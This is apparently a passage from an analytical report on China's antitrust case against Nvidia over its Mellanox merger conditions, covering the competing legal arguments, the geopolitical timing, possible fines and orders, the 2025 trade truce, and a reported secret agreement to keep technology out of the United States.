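SAMR also has a principled reason not to accept US law as an excuse. If an American rule automatically suspended a Chinese merger condition, the US government could cancel any supply commitment that China had obtained from an American company. China also regards the chip controls as illegitimate, and its Commerce Ministry was investigating them as discriminatory when SAMR announced its finding, so a Chinese agency is unlikely to accept them as a good reason for unequal treatment.

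### The case for Nvidia

Nvidia had no lawful way to do what SAMR apparently wanted. Shipping H100s to China without a licence would have violated US law, and stopping all sales would have left Chinese customers with even less. Making the best chip the rules allowed was the closest Nvidia could get to keeping its promise, and it redesigned its products at least twice to do this, according to Advisor Perspectives. It also could not ask SAMR to lift the conditions until April 2026.

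Whether this amounts to discrimination depends on which customers SAMR compares. Nothing public suggests that Nvidia favoured some Chinese customers over others when it sold the A800, H800 or H20. SAMR would have to compare Chinese customers with foreign ones, such as an American cloud company that could buy H100s without an export licence. But US export controls caused that difference, and they did not apply only to China. From October 2023 Nvidia also needed licences to sell its strongest chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The Anti-Monopoly Law's general ban on discrimination by dominant companies applies only where the seller has no justified reason for treating equivalent customers differently. A legal prohibition is a very strong reason, unless the regulator refuses to recognise the law behind it.

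Bai and colleagues infer that SAMR also judges supply terms against what customers received before the merger. Nvidia did well by that measure, because the A800, though worse than the A100, was much better than any chip Nvidia sold in April 2020.

Nvidia's most persuasive argument on competition grounds is that its conduct did not cause the harm the conditions were meant to prevent. SAMR imposed them because it feared that a company with a near-monopoly would use its power to shut out rivals, but selling weaker accelerators in China gave Huawei and other Chinese chip designers an opening. Nvidia complains in its filing that losing China's data-centre market has helped its competitors attract customers and software developers worldwide.

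Nvidia also had no commercial reason to limit sales to China. The country provided about a quarter of its revenue before the restrictions and about 12% by late 2024, according to Lim. By the time of the finding, Beijing was itself discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

Based on the publicly known wording of the conditions, SAMR has a respectable case that Nvidia failed to supply what it had promised. The claim that Nvidia discriminated unfairly is weaker, because the unfairness came from the US government. No public evidence shows that Nvidia went beyond what US law required, but SAMR's position would be much stronger if it had such evidence, for example that Nvidia held back chips it could legally have sold or charged Chinese customers unreasonable prices for less powerful ones.

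### Law enforcement or leverage

China's official position is that this is ordinary law enforcement, and SAMR said in both announcements that it was acting in accordance with the law. Wei similarly told 倪 that Nvidia accepted conditions in return for approval and that SAMR is entitled to act if the company does not keep them. By the end of 2024, the US Justice Department had also sought information about whether Nvidia was breaking American antitrust law, and French competition authorities had targeted it in their own investigation. Neither inquiry was about Mellanox, but they make it more plausible that a competition agency could have real concerns about such a dominant company.

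Others think China is using the case to put pressure on Washington. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the consulting firm Trivium China, told Lim in December 2024 that Beijing was trying to collect "bargaining chips" before Donald Trump returned to the White House. In September 2025 Kahn reported that analysts saw the finding as a way to gain leverage in Madrid, and Calcalist said the investigation was widely seen as retaliation for US chip controls. The same case can serve as both leverage and retaliation.

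Most of the evidence for this view is about timing. SAMR opened the case a week after new US controls and announced its finding during trade talks, two days after the Commerce Ministry had opened its own chip cases. By then the two governments were taking measures against each other so often that almost any date would have fallen close to another measure, but two such coincidences are harder to dismiss. If the *Financial Times* report is correct, the timing of the finding was deliberate.

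The long delay before the investigation also suggests that politics played a part. If selling degraded chips breached the conditions, the breach was public from late 2022, when Nvidia began offering the A800. SAMR opened its case about two years later. An agency might need that long to gather complaints and examine contracts, but not to learn that China was getting slower chips.

China had used its regulators to put pressure on American chip companies before. In 2023 Intel gave up its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor after failing to get Chinese approval. The same year, China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron, after its cyberspace regulator said the products posed serious security risks.

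The accusation could still be true. The best explanation is probably that China had a genuine legal claim and brought it when it was most useful. SAMR had a plausible claim under the conditions from 2022 onwards, and the trade dispute gave Beijing a reason to use it. A preliminary finding with no stated penalty is also useful in negotiations, because the government can escalate it or quietly leave it alone.

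## Penalties, the trade truce and the unfinished case, September 2025 to December 2026

SAMR announced no penalty with its preliminary finding. If a company breaks merger conditions, the Anti-Monopoly Law lets SAMR fine it, order changes to its business, or undo the merger. Nvidia's maximum fine could be less than $1 million or several billion dollars, because the law does not settle some of the questions that determine the amount.

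### The fine before and after the 2022 amendment

When Nvidia accepted the conditions in 2020, the maximum fine for breaking them was only 500,000 yuan, then about $70,000. Article 48 of the original Anti-Monopoly Law set this limit for carrying out a merger unlawfully. Under SAMR's merger rules, that category includes breaking the terms of an approval, failing to file a deal, and completing one before approval.

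The Ministry of Commerce, SAMR's predecessor in merger review, used this power in 2014 against Western Digital, an American maker of hard drives. Western Digital had bought Hitachi's hard-drive business in 2012 on condition that it run the two businesses separately. The ministry found two breaches and fined it 600,000 yuan in total, a little under $100,000.

The amended law took effect on 1 August 2022. Under Article 58, SAMR can now fine a company up to 10% of its previous year's sales if the merger restricts or may restrict competition. Otherwise, the maximum is 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. Article 63 allows SAMR to multiply a fine by two to five when a violation is especially serious.

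SAMR concluded in 2020 that the Mellanox deal could restrict competition, which suggests that the 10% maximum fine would apply. Nvidia could argue that its breach did not restrict competition because selling weaker chips in China helped its rivals. If SAMR agreed, the fine would be very small. Slaughter and May reports that in three recent cases, SAMR fined companies between 1.7 million and 1.75 million yuan for completing deals without approval.

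The conditions predate the amendment, but China's Administrative Penalty Law generally applies the rules in force when the violation took place, unless newer rules are more lenient. The US government first restricted the A100 and H100 in late August 2022, a few weeks after the higher fines took effect. If Nvidia's account of the case is right, the entire alleged breach therefore falls under the amended law.

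Nvidia might argue that Article 58 punishes the unlawful completion of a merger, and that it completed this one in April 2020. That argument would be hard to win because a company can break a supply condition only after the merger. The date would matter more if SAMR were also investigating earlier conduct, such as tying in 2021. SAMR would then have to separate the old conduct from the new, or treat both as one continuing violation and apply the higher fines to all of it.

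### Ten per cent of which sales?

Article 58 refers to the company's "sales in the previous year" without specifying whether these are Chinese or worldwide sales, or which year counts as the previous one. Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) uses Chinese sales and cites the 2015 Qualcomm case. Chinese regulators fined Qualcomm 6.09 billion yuan, or 8% of its 2013 sales in China, for abusing its dominant position in phone-chip patents. SAMR also used domestic sales when it fined the online retailer Alibaba in 2021. Neither case involved merger conditions, but regulators applied the same phrase in both. Chinese sales are therefore the more likely basis, though the law does not rule out worldwide sales.

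Caixin Global puts the maximum fine at $578.5 million, or $2.9 billion if the violation is particularly serious. That calculation uses revenue from Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2023, which ended almost two years before SAMR opened its case. In the Alibaba case, SAMR used sales from the calendar year before it opened the investigation. For Nvidia that would be 2023, which nearly matches its fiscal year to January 2024. Nvidia reported $10.3 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong for that fiscal year, so a fine of 10% would be about $1 billion.

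| Sales used | Amount | 10% | Five times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| China, year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| China, year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Worldwide, year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $6.1 billion | $30.5 billion |

These are maximums, and Qualcomm and Alibaba both paid less than 10%. Nvidia's accounts are also an imperfect guide to its sales in China, because Nvidia now assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer is headquartered, and the company that uses the chips may be somewhere else. SAMR would probably ask for more precise figures.

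Nvidia could easily afford a fine of $1 billion. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, so the fine would cost it about a day and a half of profit. A fine five times as large would cost it about a week of profit.

### Orders on the networking business

SAMR's other powers could do more damage. Article 58 also requires it to order a company to stop an unlawful merger, sell shares or assets, transfer a business, or do whatever else is needed to restore the situation that existed before the deal.

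SAMR recently used this power on a merger almost as old as Nvidia's. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it ordered Wuhan Yongtong, a Chinese pharmaceutical company, to undo its purchase of another Chinese drug maker nearly six years after the deal was completed. The companies had never filed the deal for review. The firm thinks SAMR could in theory apply the same reasoning to a multinational deal involving a large business in China.

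Separating Mellanox from Nvidia would be much harder. SAMR could not seize an Israeli business with an American owner, so it would have to rely on threats to Nvidia's sales in China.

Nvidia's August 2026 filing warns investors of less drastic possibilities: financial penalties, restrictions on its ability to do business, and "restrictions or other orders regarding our networking business, products, and services". The filing does not specify these orders, but SAMR could, for example, demand better terms for Chinese buyers of Mellanox equipment or impose closer monitoring. Singling out networking makes sense because that is the business SAMR allowed Nvidia to buy.

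### The trade truce

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, six weeks after the preliminary finding, and it looked as though the case might end. According to a White House fact sheet published on 1 November, China would terminate its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. The White House did not name Nvidia, but SAMR's case fits that description.

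China's account was much vaguer. The Commerce Ministry's statement on the truce explained in some detail how the two countries would suspend tariffs, export controls and port fees, but on companies it mentioned only a consensus on handling certain individual cases. Those cases could include Nvidia's, but the consensus is not a promise to close any investigation.

SAMR has not announced that it has closed or suspended the Nvidia case, although it publicly suspended an antitrust investigation into the American chemical company DuPont in July 2025, before the truce. Slaughter and May call the DuPont suspension procedurally unusual and note that SAMR gave no reason for it. They also find that SAMR tends to publicise investigations of foreign companies at key moments without explaining its legal grounds in detail, and cite the Nvidia case as one of several examples.

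China may have quietly frozen the case, though Chinese officials have not confirmed this. A freeze would give the United States most of what it wanted, since Nvidia would pay nothing, while letting China resume the case if relations worsened. But the public record would look much the same if SAMR were still working on a difficult investigation.

SAMR also has a reason to finish the case that has little to do with Washington. Slaughter and May counts six mergers that SAMR approved with conditions between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The conditions in all six were mainly promises about conduct, such as continuing to supply Chinese customers and keeping products compatible. Companies will take such promises less seriously if SAMR accuses Nvidia of breaking its own and then does nothing.

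### China restricts purchases of Nvidia's chips

From the summer of 2025 the Chinese government, too, kept Nvidia's accelerators out of the country. On 31 July its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, Caixin Global reports. American lawmakers had proposed requiring special features in exported chips, and Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 already had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but says the questions discouraged customers.

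The US government began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025. Nvidia says China then restricted purchases of the chip and that it could not sell its inventory.

From February 2026 the US government licensed small quantities of a better chip, the H200, for specific Chinese customers, but China restricted these sales as well. The H200 has the same basic design as the H100 with more and faster memory, so it is more powerful than either of the chips the United States barred in 2022. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments, and afterwards shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed.

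Those shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or less than $0.9 billion. A US tariff also reduced the profit on them. The licences require the chips to be inspected in the United States before they go to China, and importing them for this incurs a 25% tariff, which Nvidia has been unable to pass on to customers.

Chinese companies apparently wanted the H200. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the US official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, sent Nvidia's top lawyer a draft of the security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed the draft to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others, combined their edits, and presented the companies' position on a call with US agencies. The committee's Republican majority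 regards this as a scandal. But Teter's actions would help Nvidia in a dispute about whether it did enough to supply China, because they suggest the company worked hard to make the sales possible.

In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market. It could still ship products not subject to export controls, such as gaming and workstation GPUs, but could not offer a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve. Its forecast for the quarter to January 2027 still assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

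This weakens a complaint about inadequate supply, at least for the period after August 2025. SAMR cannot reasonably blame Nvidia for failing to deliver H20s and H200s that China stopped customers from buying. It is also harder to argue that Chinese customers suffered from the lack of better chips when their own government turned down the H200, which is more powerful than the H100.

SAMR would still have a case about the period from 2022 to the summer of 2025, because China's later restrictions do not change what Nvidia sold then. Chinese companies were eager to buy in those years and got the weaker chips. The discrimination complaint could also extend to 2026. By then Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin, a system two generations newer than the H200, to cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, so customers in China were still getting a worse offer than those in the United States.

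### Eligibility for release

From April 2026, Nvidia could apply for release from the conditions, but it is not publicly known whether it did. *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, mentions that Nvidia became eligible but does not mention an application. Nvidia's August filing does not mention one either where it discusses the Mellanox commitments.

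SAMR had feared that Nvidia would use its near-monopoly in accelerators to sell Mellanox equipment. Nvidia could make a good argument that it has little power to force anything on Chinese customers when it can hardly sell them data-centre accelerators.

The argument is weaker for networking, where Mellanox had a strong position of its own. Chinese data centres that cannot buy Nvidia's accelerators need accelerators from Huawei and other domestic companies, and some will want to connect those chips with Mellanox equipment. The interoperability condition may therefore matter more to China now than it did in 2020.

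The preliminary finding also makes this an awkward time to apply, because Nvidia would be asking SAMR to release it from promises the agency thinks it has broken. An application might also prompt SAMR to look more closely at Nvidia's conduct. But a breach does not necessarily rule out release. In October 2015, less than a year after fining Western Digital, the Ministry of Commerce let the company combine most of its operations with the former Hitachi business.

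### The agreement to keep technology outside the United States

In December 2026 the approval also became a political problem for Nvidia in Washington. Two U.S. House committees were questioning the company's executives about chip smuggling and its dealings with China, and on 2 December they interviewed Teter behind closed doors. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, said afterwards that Teter had revealed a secret agreement "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" as a condition of the Mellanox purchase (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar: NVIDIA's Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns*, 2026).

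Moolenaar did not specify which technology the agreement covered, where it had to stay or whether the agreement was still in force, according to The Jerusalem Post. It is also unknown whether the agreement was one of the two confidential conditions. Nvidia declined to comment, and SAMR did not immediately respond.

Neither committee included a transcript in its press release. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published five takeaways from the same interview, and none of them mentions Mellanox. The omission is only weak evidence against Moolenaar's account, since most of the takeaways concern chip smuggling and a company called Megaspeed, which the committee was investigating.

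Jensen Huang acknowledged a "nonpublic" agreement at a Senate hearing the next day, so some such agreement very likely exists. Its content is less certain. Moolenaar, a critic of Nvidia, was paraphrasing, and he was using the interview to argue for new export-control legislation. He also described the agreement as one with the Chinese Communist Party, although SAMR negotiated and approved the merger conditions. But Teter's interview was transcribed, so a false summary would be easy to expose if the committees released the transcript.

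A promise of this kind would have made sense for China in 2020. American export controls apply to US-made goods wherever they are sold, but to foreign-made goods only in certain cases, such as when they contain enough American technology. Keeping Mellanox's development or production in Israel could therefore have left more of its equipment outside the controls. This would have served the same purpose as the right to stockpile.

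Nvidia still has a large networking business in Israel. About 6,200 employees there support research, operations and sales, according to its August filing. That is consistent with an agreement to keep technology outside the United States, but Nvidia would also have had good commercial reasons to keep Mellanox's engineers there.

If the agreement is one of the confidential conditions, it was probably still binding in December 2026, because SAMR had not lifted any of the seven. If it was a separate undertaking, it may have had its own end date. Moolenaar did not say that Nvidia had broken the agreement, so his statement does not show whether the agreement is connected to the preliminary finding.

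Nvidia published its latest results on 17 November 2026 but was filing its full quarterly report later than usual (Seyfferth, 2026, *Nvidia reicht Quartalsbericht bei der SEC erst später ein*). In its previous report, from August, Nvidia had warned that the case could still lead to penalties. When Reuters reported on Moolenaar's statement on 3 December, SAMR had still not announced a final decision, almost two years after opening the investigation.
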